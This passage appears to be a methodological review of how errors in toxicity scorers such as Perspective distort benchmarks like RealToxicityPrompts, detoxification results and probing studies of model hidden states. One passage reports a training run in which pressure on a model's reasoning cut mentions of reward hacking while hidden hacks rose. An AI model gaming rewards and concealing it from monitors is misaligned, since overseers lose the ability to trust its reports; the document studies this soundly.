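
Comparing replies within each half removes the false gap, but only if the team knows which cue to look for and has recorded it. The comparison also doesn't correct the scorer's errors. Suppose toxic prompts do have an effect, and replies are truly toxic 20% of the time after a toxic prompt and 10% of the time after a harmless one. The measured difference between replies to flagged and unflagged prompts would be 5.6 points in the pairs that name no group and 1.4 points in the pairs that name one, because most of the flagged prompts in the second set are harmless.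 The team might then report that models resist provocation better when the conversation is about a minority, although the true effect is 10 points in both halves.

### Why high accuracy is not enough

The scorer in this example classifies 83% of texts correctly. If only a tenth of the pairs named a group, it would classify 92% correctly, which matches Perspective's accuracy on the news comments. It would be no better at classifying any kind of text, and it would still flag 18.6% of replies after a flagged prompt and 15.2% after an unflagged one.

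A simulation in *Benchmark Illusion* shows that a less accurate scorer can give a better estimate. In the simulation, half of 10,000 patients receive a new antibiotic, and an LLM reads all the patients' medical notes to label who had an adverse reaction. The drug's true effect is a logistic regression coefficient of 1.0, meaning it multiplies the odds of a reaction by 2.7.

| How the labels go wrong | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
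|---|---|---|
| 15% of all labels flipped at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug, 1% in the comparison group | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug, 30% in the comparison group | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The three estimates are that the drug multiplies the odds by 1.9, 1.4 and 4.2. The two more accurate sets of labels are almost equally accurate, but one makes the drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look much more dangerous.

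Random flips in a yes-or-no label make the two groups look more alike and pull the estimate towards zero. A true "yes" can only turn into a "no" and a true "no" into a "yes", so the error always depends on the truth. The rule that random error in an outcome only makes an estimate less precise applies to scores that can be wrong in either direction, so the 0.62 doesn't contradict it.

Classifier errors can exaggerate or reverse an estimated relationship as well as hide it. Many researchers assume that errors can only hide a relationship, which TeBlunthuis and colleagues call a misconception. The assumption holds for random errors in a linear regression with one explanatory variable. With several explanatory variables, or in a logistic regression, even random errors can push an estimate away from zero. In one of the paper's simulations of systematic error, a classifier with 74% accuracy measured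 an explanatory variable. The estimated effect had the wrong sign, although the classifier's labels correlated at only -0.17 with the part of the outcome that the regression left unexplained.

In real data, too, a model's accuracy and its agreement with human labels are weak guides to the estimate it will produce. *Benchmark Illusion* re-analysed a trial of a literacy programme in 30 American schools, where human graders' scores of pupils' essays had given an estimated effect of 0.44. Eight LLMs graded the same essays, and their scores gave estimates from 0.19 to 0.35. The model that agreed best with the human graders, at a correlation of 0.73, gave a fairly low estimate, while the model with the highest estimate had a correlation of only 0.65. In a second re-analysis, of how Russian state television assigns credit and blame for economic news, some models reproduced the original finding and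 others reversed it.

A researcher also can't tell from accuracy which way a judge errs. On *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a benchmark with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, Gemma-2-9B was right 83% of the time and GPT-4.1 mini 85%. Gemma wrongly flagged 27% of harmless texts and missed 8% of harmful ones, while GPT-4.1 mini wrongly flagged 6% and missed 25%.

The balance between false alarms and missed toxic texts also depends on the kind of text. In *Lost in Moderation*'s tests, Perspective wrongly flagged 3.3% of harmless news comments and missed 20.9% of toxic ones. On HateXplain, a set of short, explicit posts, it wrongly flagged 42.3% of the harmless posts. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written and mostly implicit hate speech, it missed 75.4% of the toxic texts. The news comments were probably the easiest test, because they included only texts that all the annotators had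 agreed on. A team that validated Perspective on news comments would therefore know little about its errors on chatbot replies.

Errors confined to one subject can have little effect on a classifier's overall scores. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, found that classifiers trained on LLM labels wrongly flagged comments about border control. These comments made up about 1% of the test set but four to five times that share of the false flags. Removing them changed the F1 score, averaged over both classes, by at most 0.004. The size of the excess is uncertain because the test set had only about 11 such comments, but a study of attitudes to border control would depend on comments like these.

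Researchers can miss such errors even when they check against human labels, if the sample is small. Törnberg argues that comparing an LLM's labels with a few human labels is unlikely to reveal the dialect bias, partly because the cues are implicit and a researcher may not know to look for them.

Researchers rarely go beyond such checks. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used trained text classifiers, most of them in communication science. Of these studies, 44% used the classifier's labels as explanatory variables and 40% used them as outcomes. Although 85% reported a measure of performance such as precision or recall, only 19% mentioned that the classifier had mislabelled texts, and only one corrected its estimates for the errors. The review predates the widespread use of LLM judges and doesn't cover research on chatbot safety, where researchers may handle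 these errors better or worse.

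## RealToxicityPrompts, where one tool selects the prompts, scores the outputs and guides the fixes

The regressions on news comments used Perspective's labels on only one side. In the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark, Perspective determines which texts enter the data and scores both the prompts and the replies. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the benchmark to find out how easily a language model produces toxic text when it continues a sentence from the web.

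### How the benchmark works

Gehman and colleagues started from OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored sentences with Perspective and took 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, for a total of 100,000. They then split each sentence into a prompt and its human-written continuation, and scored the two halves separately with Perspective. About 22,000 of the prompts score 0.5 or more, the benchmark's threshold for toxicity.

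RealToxicityPrompts uses equal quotas to include far more toxic text than a random sample would. Only 2.1% of the documents in OpenWebText score 0.5 or more, compared with half the sentences in the benchmark.

To test a model, a researcher has it continue each prompt 25 times, for up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Perspective scores every output. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 outputs scores 0.5 or more. Gehman and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-3. The models' expected maximum toxicity was 0.71 to 0.78 after toxic prompts and 0.49 to 0.58 after harmless ones. Their toxicity probability was 82% to 90% after toxic prompts and 44% to 60% after harmless ones.

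Both figures describe a worst case, and both rise with the number of outputs. If each output had a 3% chance of scoring as toxic, whatever the prompt, the toxicity probability would be 53%.

The scorer was also less reliable on the outputs than on ordinary web text. Three of the researchers judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs. Their judgements correlated with Perspective's scores at 0.83 for the web documents and 0.65 for the outputs.

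Perspective then guided the attempts to make GPT-2 less toxic. The most successful change to the model's training was further training on documents with low toxicity scores, which reduced the share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic output from 88% to 59%. Since the same tool chose the documents and graded the result, some of this drop could come from the model learning to avoid text whose toxicity Perspective overrates. Banning a list of swear words and slurs lowered the figure only from 88% to 81%. Most of the toxic scores remained when the model couldn't produce those words, which is some evidence that Perspective was not simply counting bad words.

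A third method, PPLM, uses a small separate classifier to steer the model away from toxic text during generation. It did best, at 49%, but Gehman and colleagues sampled only ten outputs per prompt for PPLM because it was slow. The highest of ten scores tends to be lower than the highest of 25, so the smaller sample may explain part of its lead.

### What selecting by score does to the correlation

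Across the 100,000 sentences, the toxicity scores of prompts and their human continuations correlate at -0.08. Gehman and colleagues took this to mean that toxicity in their documents is usually confined to one half of a sentence. But choosing sentences by their overall score can produce a negative correlation even if the scores of the two halves are unrelated.

Suppose each half of a sentence is toxic 20% of the time, independently of the other half, and the sentence counts as toxic if either half is. Then 36% of sentences are toxic. A researcher samples equal numbers of toxic and harmless sentences.

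| Prompt | Continuation | Share of all sentences | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Toxic | 4% | 5.6% |
| Toxic | Harmless | 16% | 22.2% |
| Harmless | Toxic | 16% | 22.2% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 64% | 50% |

The correlation between prompt toxicity and continuation toxicity is zero among all sentences and -0.11 in the sample. In both groups, 20% of continuations are toxic after a toxic prompt. After a harmless prompt, the share rises from 20% among all sentences to 31% in the sample, because a sentence with a harmless first half can count toward the toxic quota only if its second half is toxic.

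The distortion grows as toxicity gets rarer. If each half were toxic 1% of the time, which is closer to the real web, the same sampling would produce a correlation of -0.32. The measured correlation of -0.08 is much weaker, so the two halves of ordinary web sentences are probably positively correlated.

A rough calculation suggests how much selecting sentences by toxicity lowered the correlation between prompt and continuation toxicity. Suppose that 2.1% of sentences are toxic, the same share as for documents, and that the benchmark took half its sentences from the toxic ones. A correlation of -0.08 then implies that about one toxic sentence in eight is toxic in both halves. In the original web text, the correlation would be about 0.21, and a continuation would be toxic 22% of the time after a toxic prompt and 1% of the time after a harmless one. In the benchmark, those rates would be 22%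 and 30%.

The 0.21 is only an indication, because the real scores are continuous and the sampling used four bands. It also describes Perspective's scores, and a cue that appears in both halves could raise both scores.

At least one paper, *GLaM* (2021), which introduced a large language model from Google, noted the effect. It plotted the toxicity of continuations against that of prompts, and attributed the relatively high toxicity of human continuations after low-scoring prompts to how the benchmark was sampled.

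The selection affects which prompts a model receives, but it has no direct effect on the output scores because the model writes its own continuations. By the calculation above, nearly a third of the benchmark's harmless prompts come from sentences that turned toxic in the second half, compared with about 1% on the web. Some of those prompts probably lead towards a toxic ending. Gehman and colleagues found that the harmless prompts that drew toxic text from every model often contained an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of". Their finding that innocuous prompts can produce toxic text still holds, but the rate they measured is probably higher than it would be for harmless prompts drawn at random.

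### Whether models repeat toxicity more than people do

In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2026) used the human continuations as a baseline for language models. They gave about 22,000 of the prompts to six models from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families. They then used Perspective to score 25 outputs per prompt for general toxicity, profanity, insults, threats, sexually explicit text and attacks on identity. They concluded that language models replicate and amplify toxicity more than human language does.

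The table gives their averages over the six kinds of score. The human figures are calculated from the differences they report between models and people.

| | After toxic prompts | After harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score among 25 model outputs | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Score of the one human continuation | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Correlation with the prompt's score, models | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Correlation with the prompt's score, people | -0.03 | 0.08 |

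The first two rows compare the worst of 25 texts with a single text. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, one text would average 0.50 and the highest of 25 would average 0.96. The excess of 0.27 after toxic prompts is therefore no evidence that a typical model output is more toxic than a typical human continuation. After harmless prompts, the worst of the models' 25 outputs scores slightly lower than the single human text. This is less surprising given that many of the human texts are in the benchmark because they are toxic. On the general toxicity score, the human continuations average higher after harmless prompts (0.39) than after toxic ones (0.32).

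The human correlations also show the effects of selection. Over all prompts they average 0.02, but they range from -0.04 to -0.03 for general toxicity, profanity and insults, and from 0.17 to 0.19 for threats, sexually explicit text and attacks on identity. The benchmark selected sentences by their general toxicity score, which is closely related to the scores for profanity and insults but only weakly to the other three. People therefore appear to repeat toxicity mainly in the kinds that the selection affected least. Threats and sexual content may also persist through a sentence more than rudeness does, but the three higher correlations are close to the 0.21 from the rough calculation.

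Taking the highest of 25 scores also raises the models' correlations, because the highest score depends much less on chance than the score of a single output. Suppose a fifth of prompts are toxic, and each output is toxic 10% of the time after a toxic prompt and 5% of the time after a harmless one. The correlation between the toxicity of a prompt and the toxicity of a single output is 0.08. If the researcher instead records whether any of 25 outputs is toxic, the correlation rises to 0.19, although the model's behavior is the same.

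Some of the gap is likely to remain. Selection should matter little among toxic prompts, since the sentence is already toxic whatever follows, yet the models' correlation there is still 0.30 higher than the human one. Splitting the prompts at 0.5 also tends to make correlations smaller than they would be over the whole scale. There is therefore good evidence that models' outputs follow the toxicity scores of their prompts, but it is still open whether they do so more closely than people's sentences do. Waldis and colleagues could get closer to an answer by using one randomly chosen output per prompt, and closer still by also weighting the sentences back to their frequency on the web.

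Even then, the correlation would not show that the prompt's toxicity causes the difference between outputs. The models see only the prompt, so something in it must be the cause, but that could be its subject, or a word that the output repeats and Perspective overrates. With one text on each side, the example of prompts that name a group gave a false correlation of only 0.07, so one such cue is unlikely to explain correlations of 0.27 to 0.40.

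A correlation reveals little about the amount of toxicity. Waldis and colleagues tested models that had undergone instruction tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. These models' highest scores averaged 0.33 after toxic prompts and 0.09 after harmless ones, far below those of untuned models, yet their correlation among harmless prompts was higher, at 0.52. At such low scores, nearly all the outputs are presumably harmless, and the correlation mostly reflects which harmless texts Perspective rates slightly higher than others.

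### Training a model against the scorer

In 2021, Welbl and colleagues tested how far they could lower these scores, and had people check the results. They tried three methods on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, small by today's standards, trained on a web collection called C4. The first was to filter the training data by Perspective score at three thresholds, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. The second was to filter the output. The model wrote up to four continuations, stopping as soon as a separate classifier scored one below 0.01. If none passed, it kept the one with the lowest score. The third method was PPLM.

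| Intervention | At least one toxic output in 25, toxic prompts | The same, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| Training data below 0.2 | 63% | 28% |
| Training data below 0.1 | 56% | 20% |
| Training data below 0.05 | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| Training data below 0.05 and output filter | 8% | 1% |
| All three methods | 8% | 1% |

The output filter did better than any of the training filters, although it didn't use Perspective. It may still make many of the same mistakes as Perspective, because Welbl and colleagues trained its classifier on Civil Comments, the dataset Jigsaw released.

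For the human check, they took 300 outputs from each version of the model and had at least three people rate each output. Most outputs from the improved models had low scores, so they included more of the high-scoring ones and then weighted the ratings to correct for this. The comparison with human continuations lacks this correction. Agreement between raters was moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

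Average human ratings mostly fell along with average Perspective scores, so the interventions did make the model less toxic. For prompts from tweets in two dialects, the strictest training filter lowered the average human rating from about 0.1 to 0.02 (standard error 0.03) in African-American English and 0.04 (standard error 0.04) in White-aligned English. After filtering, the human ratings showed no gap between the dialects, but Perspective still scored at least one output as toxic for 22% of the African-American English prompts and 14% of the White-aligned English prompts.

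After the strongest interventions, most of the outputs that still scored high were false positives. An invented example shows how quickly this can happen as toxic outputs become rarer. Suppose a scorer catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. When 10% of a model's outputs are toxic, 83% of the flagged texts are toxic. When an intervention has cut toxic outputs to 0.5%, only 18% are. The scorer now flags 2.4% of all outputs and would flag 2% even if none were toxic, so almost any further improvement in the score has to come from changing harmless text.

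Many of these texts contain identity terms. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 from the model with the strictest training filter. Further training against the score would mainly teach the model to avoid that word.

The human ratings are an imperfect standard because the raters saw the prompt and judged whether the continuation added to its toxicity, while Perspective scored the continuation alone. Some disagreements may come from continuations that only repeated what the prompt had said. The benchmark's 20-token limit can also mislead Perspective by cutting a longer word down to its first letters, such as "ass". Welbl and colleagues avoided this in the human check by using longer outputs and removing incomplete sentences. Perspective's results for these outputs were similar overall to those for the short ones.

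### What the filter cost

Welbl and colleagues measured how filtering the training data affected the model's loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts a text. The strictest filter raised the loss by 7% on the documents Perspective scored as least toxic and by 34% on those scoring 0.5 or more. The larger increase is partly intended, since a model trained on less abuse should be worse at predicting it.

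The filter also made the model worse at predicting text unrelated to abuse. Before filtering, the loss was almost the same for Wikipedia sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412), but afterwards it was higher for the female actors. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering, and their loss increased the most. Tweets in African-American English already had a higher loss than tweets in White-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap. Gehman and colleagues had warned in 2020 that filtering with Perspective could remove text by African-American authors.

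Perspective's scores of the model's output can't reveal this damage, because they rate only the text that the model does write. Loss can miss it too. Welbl and colleagues proved that if an output filter accepts at least a share ε of a model's texts, it can raise the loss per token by at most

-ln(ε) / n,

where n is the length of the text in tokens. For a filter that accepts 1% of texts, and texts of 100 tokens, the limit is 0.046. A filter that rejected everything about female actors could therefore leave the average loss on sentences about them nearly unchanged. A large difference in loss between groups is evidence of bias, but a small one is weak evidence of fairness.

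### Later work on training against a scorer

More recent methods of reducing toxicity train the model directly on preferences between texts, which a scorer can supply. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) compared two sources of preferences on a model with one billion parameters. One was an ordinary toxicity classifier that reads the text, and the other was a set of probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal state. Separate probes that had played no part in the training became much worse at detecting toxicity after training against the text classifier, but kept most of their accuracy after training against probes. Probes refitted after training were highly accurate again. A scorer validated on a model before such training may therefore be unreliable on the same model afterwards, even if the information it needs is still there.

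Google has since reported a case in which training reduced the signs of reward hacking but not the hacking itself. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In this run, the training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

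If the 26% reflects the number of hacks, the model took about four times as many shortcuts without mentioning them at the end as at the start. A team that measured hacking by what the model wrote in its reasoning would have reported a large improvement. In a comparable run without that pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often throughout, so the pressure is the likely cause of the drop. The run was small and separate from any model that Google released, and the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

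The outcome was better for toxicity in 2021, when the human ratings fell along with the scores. Toxicity is visible in the output, so there are fewer ways for a model to remain toxic without showing it. In both cases, though, the researchers needed evidence that the training had not targeted to tell whether the behavior had changed.

### Repeating these studies after Perspective closes

Jigsaw's unannounced updates to Perspective have made results from different years hard to compare. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the benchmark's prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to harmless and 232 changed the other way, reducing the number of toxic prompts by 49%.

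The change affects every stage of the benchmark. The sentences were selected using scores from an older version of Perspective, so the quotas no longer match the new scores. "Toxic prompts" therefore refers to different sets of texts in a 2020 paper and in one that rescored the prompts. The average prompt scored 0.29 in Gehman and colleagues' paper and 0.19 in Waldis and colleagues' subset, which was meant to have the same distribution of scores as the full dataset. Retraining is a likely reason for the difference, and it could also explain part of the apparent progress between the five models of 2020 and the six newer ones, whose expected maximum after toxic prompts was 0.67 on the general toxicity score.

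Welbl and colleagues had a similar problem. They reported that their best combination reduced toxicity probability 6-fold for toxic prompts and 17-fold for harmless ones, compared with the previous best method. But they copied the older method's scores from the 2020 paper. If Jigsaw had retrained Perspective since then, some of the reduction could have come from the change in the scorer. Their comparisons with their own unfiltered model are less vulnerable to this problem.

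After 31 December 2026, researchers won't be able to settle such questions by rescoring the old outputs with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, and they urge other researchers to archive theirs with the date, the threshold and, where known, the version. Researchers can use an archive to recalculate a published correlation or to test a new classifier on texts with known Perspective scores. They can't use it to score a new model's outputs, and the benchmark requires scores for 25 outputs per prompt.

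For new studies, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights, so that the version stays fixed. A fixed version makes a study repeatable, but it doesn't make the classifier independent of Perspective. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets from three Jigsaw competitions. If Detoxify reproduced a result from Perspective, the two might have made the same mistakes.

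## Explaining toxic output from a model's internal states

A prompt's toxicity score helps predict how toxic a model's continuation will score, but it doesn't show what happens inside the model. In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis and colleagues measured how much information about toxicity models' internal states carry and compared it with how toxic the models' output is. They concluded that models are less toxic when they "know more" about the toxicity of the prompt. They used Perspective to measure both the toxicity that the internal states are said to represent and the toxicity of the output.

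### How the probes work

When a language model processes a text, each of its layers turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe estimates some property of the text from those numbers by giving each one a weight and adding up the results:

estimated score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + ... + b.

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the estimates come close to known scores. Researchers keep probes this simple because a more powerful classifier might compute the toxicity itself, while a linear one can succeed only if the hidden states already contain the information in an accessible form.

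Waldis and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of a prompt and, separately, of an output. They trained probes at every layer in four set-ups. They measured a probe's success by the correlation between its estimates and the actual scores, and they call this correlation information strength.

| Set-up | Hidden states of | Perspective score to predict | Highest success | Highest correlation with output toxicity, across six kinds of toxicity |
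|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompt | Prompt's | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Forward | Output | Prompt's | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Output | Output | Output's | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Backward | Prompt | Highest of 25 outputs | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Every probe predicts a Perspective score, and the outcome, a model's expected maximum toxicity, is also based on Perspective scores. The last column correlates the probes' success with that outcome, so both measures depend on Perspective. In the Backward set-up, they even use the same scores. The probe predicts the highest of the 25 scores, and the study compares its success with the average of those highest scores.

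This design is less circular than a study that correlates two scores directly, because the explanatory variable is how predictable a score is, not how high it is. If every Perspective score were 0.1 too high, the outcome would rise but the probes' performance would not change.

### What a successful probe has found

A correlation of 0.83 means the probe accounts for 69% of the variation in Perspective's scores for the prompts. Some of that variation is error, and the probe may have learned to predict the error as well as toxicity.

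It is possible to calculate how far this could go. If the probe's estimates correlate with Perspective's scores at r, and human judgements correlate with the same scores at q, then the correlation between the estimates and the human judgements must lie between

rq - √((1 - r²)(1 - q²)) and rq + √((1 - r²)(1 - q²)).

In Gehman and colleagues' check, q was 0.83 for web documents and 0.65 for model outputs. For web documents, r is also 0.83, so the probe's estimates must correlate with human judgement at 0.38 or more, and the probe has found at least some real toxicity. For outputs, r is 0.72 and the lower limit is -0.06, so a probe could predict Perspective's scores this well even if its estimates didn't correlate with human judgement at all. Both limits are worst cases, and the human figures come from small samples and an older version of Perspective.

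Waldis and colleagues tested whether the hidden states contain information about Perspective's scores. In a control task, they shuffled the scores at random and retrained the probes. The probes then did far worse, so their original success doesn't come from an ability to fit any set of numbers. A second check, from information theory, gave similar results. It measured how much the hidden states help to compress the scores, which indicates how regular the pattern is. These checks show that the hidden states do contain information about the scores, but they can't show that the scores are right, because a scorer that overrates every sentence with a swear word also follows a regular pattern.

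The study contains evidence that single words matter a great deal. Waldis and colleagues had Perspective score each word of a prompt separately, then compared the score of the most toxic word with that of the whole prompt. For general toxicity, profanity and sexually explicit text, the word scored higher on average. The probes also did best in the first third of the layers, which tend to represent individual words more than sentence meaning.

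Waldis and colleagues do not report an obvious baseline, a classifier that predicts the same Perspective scores from the words of the prompt alone. Research on probes for harmful requests suggests that this baseline could matter. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes distinguished malicious requests from ordinary ones with over 98% accuracy, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%. They then had a language model replace the harmful content and keep the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled most of these harmless requests malicious, with accuracy between 8% and 37%.

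Other probes detect more than words. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used XSTest, a set of prompts in which alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless requests. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. On a second set of prompts, the lead was 0.03 to 0.20, depending on the model, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a classifier based on word statistics also did significantly worse than the probe. The probes in *Aligned Probing* could be detecting only words or something more.

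### Six kinds of toxicity

Waldis and colleagues compared Perspective's six scores and found that models produce more of the kinds of toxicity that their hidden states represent more strongly. The correlation reached 0.81 in the Input set-up.

With only six points, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.81 runs from about 0 to 0.98. The reported 0.81 is also the highest value from many layers. The six scores are not independent either, since general toxicity, profanity and insults correlate strongly with one another.

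The kinds of toxicity that depend on single words could produce the correlation by themselves. A linear probe can easily detect a swear word, and an output that repeats the word will get a high toxicity score. Consistent with this, Waldis and colleagues report that hidden states represent the word-dependent kinds more strongly and that models score higher on them.

The prompts' average score for each kind of toxicity, which is calculated without hidden states, does about as well as the probes. This average is 0.19 for general toxicity and 0.04 for threats. Across the six kinds, it correlates with the toxicity of the output at 0.71 after toxic prompts and 0.93 after harmless ones. Perspective may simply give higher scores on some scales than on others, and higher scores usually vary more, which gives a probe more variation to predict.

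### Twelve models

The "know more" finding comes from comparing six models with their instruction-tuned versions. The probes were better at recovering a prompt's toxicity from the hidden states of models whose output was less toxic. The correlation reached -0.89 for toxic prompts in the Forward set-up, which is too strong to be due to chance even with only 12 models.

But the 12 models form two groups. After toxic prompts, the highest toxicity scores averaged 0.58 to 0.63 for the six original models and 0.21 to 0.42 for the six instruction-tuned ones. Whether a model was instruction-tuned therefore correlates with output toxicity at -0.94, more strongly than the probes' success does at -0.89. If success and toxicity were unrelated within each group, their overall correlation would be the product of their correlations with instruction tuning. Success would then need to correlate with instruction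 tuning at 0.95 to produce the -0.89.

Instruction tuning changes many things about a model, so it could reduce toxicity and also make the prompt's toxicity easier to recover without either effect causing the other. Better toxicity scores would not remove this confounding. Waldis and colleagues could test for it by calculating the correlation among only the six tuned models, whose toxicity varies enough for a rough comparison.

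In the Forward set-up, cause and effect could also run the other way. The probe reads the hidden states of the output, and tuned models often write phrases like "as a helpful assistant". Suppose a fifth of the prompts are toxic, and a model answers half of these with a stock phrase that it never uses otherwise. The phrase would then correlate at 0.67 with prompt toxicity. A probe could recover the prompt's toxicity from the model's polite reply, and it would succeed because the reply was low in toxicity. Consistent with this, instruction tuning increased the information about prompts most clearly in the Forward set-up and the upper layers.

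Waldis and colleagues checked whether stock phrases explain the low toxicity of tuned models. When they removed outputs containing the most frequent phrases, toxicity rose slightly but stayed well below that of the original models. They describe this check only for output toxicity, not for the probes.

Two of their other results fit poorly with the idea that encoding more information about toxicity makes a model less toxic. One comes from three models that other researchers had trained to be less toxic by direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one text over another. The models' output became less toxic, but the probes recovered less information about toxicity in every set-up, the opposite of the pattern across the 12 models. The probes also recovered less about the length of the prompt, so the training seems to have disturbed the hidden states in general.

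The other result comes from testing four wordings of the instruction to continue a text. A tuned model's toxicity varied by up to 0.09 on one of the scores, but the information about the prompt's toxicity in the prompt's hidden states varied by only about 0.001. Something other than that information must have caused the difference in output.

In the Backward set-up, the probes predicted output scores better for models with more toxic output, with a correlation across models of 0.71 for toxic prompts. Some of this correlation may arise because less toxic models' scores have less predictable variation. Suppose chance adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a model's output scores. If the predictable part has a standard deviation of 0.2, the best possible probe reaches a correlation of 0.89. If a less toxic model's scores are so low that the predictable part has a standard deviation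 of only 0.05, the best possible correlation is 0.45, even if the hidden states contain the same information.

### What happens when a model skips a layer

A correlation between probes and behavior can't establish a cause, so Waldis and colleagues also ran an experiment. They had the original OLMo model skip one layer at a time, from layer 2 to layer 10, where the probes did particularly well. Toxicity rose by 2.0 on average and by 6.2 when the model skipped layer 7. These are presumably points on a scale of 0 to 100, so the average rise is 0.02 on Perspective's scale, where OLMo scored 0.58 after toxic prompts. Waldis and colleagues concluded that information about the prompt's toxicity causes models to write less toxic text.

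The experiment removes part of the circularity because the researchers choose which layer the model skips, so the explanatory variable no longer depends on Perspective. It provides better evidence than any of the correlations do that something in these layers affects the output's score.

The increase in toxicity is weaker evidence that the layer matters because it carries information about toxicity. A layer also contributes to grammar, subject matter and everything else the model does, and skipping it removes all of that. The study does not compare this result with skipping later layers, where the probes recover less. If skipping one of those raised toxicity just as much, the loss of information about toxicity would be an unlikely explanation. The study also does not report whether the model still wrote fluent text with the layer skipped.

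Damage could also raise the toxicity measure directly, because the measure takes the highest of 25 scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 25 lies on average about two standard deviations above the mean. If damage made the model's writing less predictable, and the standard deviation of its scores grew from 0.15 to 0.16, the measure could rise by about 0.02 with no change in the average score. Layer 7's rise of 0.062 would require a standard deviation of about 0.18. Real toxicity scores don't follow a bell curve, but the mechanism doesn't depend on that assumption.

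Profanity rose the most, by up to 16.0 points, while threats rose only slightly. Waldis and colleagues see this as support for their explanation, because the link between information and toxicity was also stronger for kinds of toxicity that depend on particular words. The same pattern would also be expected if a damaged model were more likely to produce stray swear words.

*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) uses a more selective intervention, subtracting only a direction associated with toxic words from the hidden states. It also reports the effect on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so readers can see how much general ability the model loses with each reduction in toxicity. Subtracting the direction at the place that worked best in GPT-2 had almost no effect in a model with 8 billion parameters, which is a reason for caution about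 a result from OLMo alone. In these tests, removing something related to toxicity made the output less toxic, not more. The two results need not conflict, because a direction that promotes toxic words is different from information about the prompt. However, a probe's success doesn't show which of them it has found.

A probe may detect information that has little influence on what the model writes next. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced which internal features of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, raised the score of a toxicity probe. When they removed features that mattered for the probe but not for the next token, the probe's score fell from 103 to 41 and the next token never changed. The unchanged token is partly a result of how they chose the features. Removing features that mattered for both the probe and the next token lowered the score by a similar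 amount, but changed the next token in 38% of cases. The test covered only a single token, so removing the first set of features could still affect the toxicity of a longer output.

### What other labels would add

Palit and colleagues trained their probe on pairs of toxic and neutral sentences instead of Perspective's scores. Even so, two features in the first layer carried most of the information. One responded to insults about a person's intelligence or sanity, and the other to strong swear words and slurs. Changing the source of the labels therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe will detect more than offensive words. Swear words often help make a text toxic, so relying on them is a problem mainly when a text quotes them or uses them harmlessly.

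Using a second scorer for both the targets and the outcome would be most informative if the -0.89 disappeared, because two scorers that agree may share the same mistakes. Choosing an LLM judge as the second scorer would not rule out shared mistakes. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), GPT-5-mini agreed with human labels on 86.4% of texts, but it labelled 748 harmless texts as hate and only 270 hateful texts as harmless.

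Several probing studies have used labels from other sources, though these sources are not always independent. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on 561,808 labelled comments from a Jigsaw dataset. The labels are not Perspective scores, but they still reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) uses scorers both to choose its prompts and to label the hidden states. It takes 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with toxicity scores above 0.5, has a model continue them, and scores the continuations with a toxicity classifier. It then removes one token at a time and labels the token toxic if the score falls far enough. The method uses those tokens' hidden states to locate toxicity in the model. If the classifier wrongly flagged a sentence because it named a group, the group's name would be labeled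 toxic, and the method would look for toxicity in the model's representation of that name.

Human ratings would be the most useful addition, and rating the prompts would be fairly cheap. All 12 models in *Aligned Probing* received the same prompts, so one set of, say, 2,000 rated prompts could provide new targets for every model's Input and Forward probes. Waldis and colleagues could also train a probe to predict the difference between Perspective's score and the human rating. If that probe succeeded, the hidden states would contain information about Perspective's errors, which could explain some of the original probes' success.

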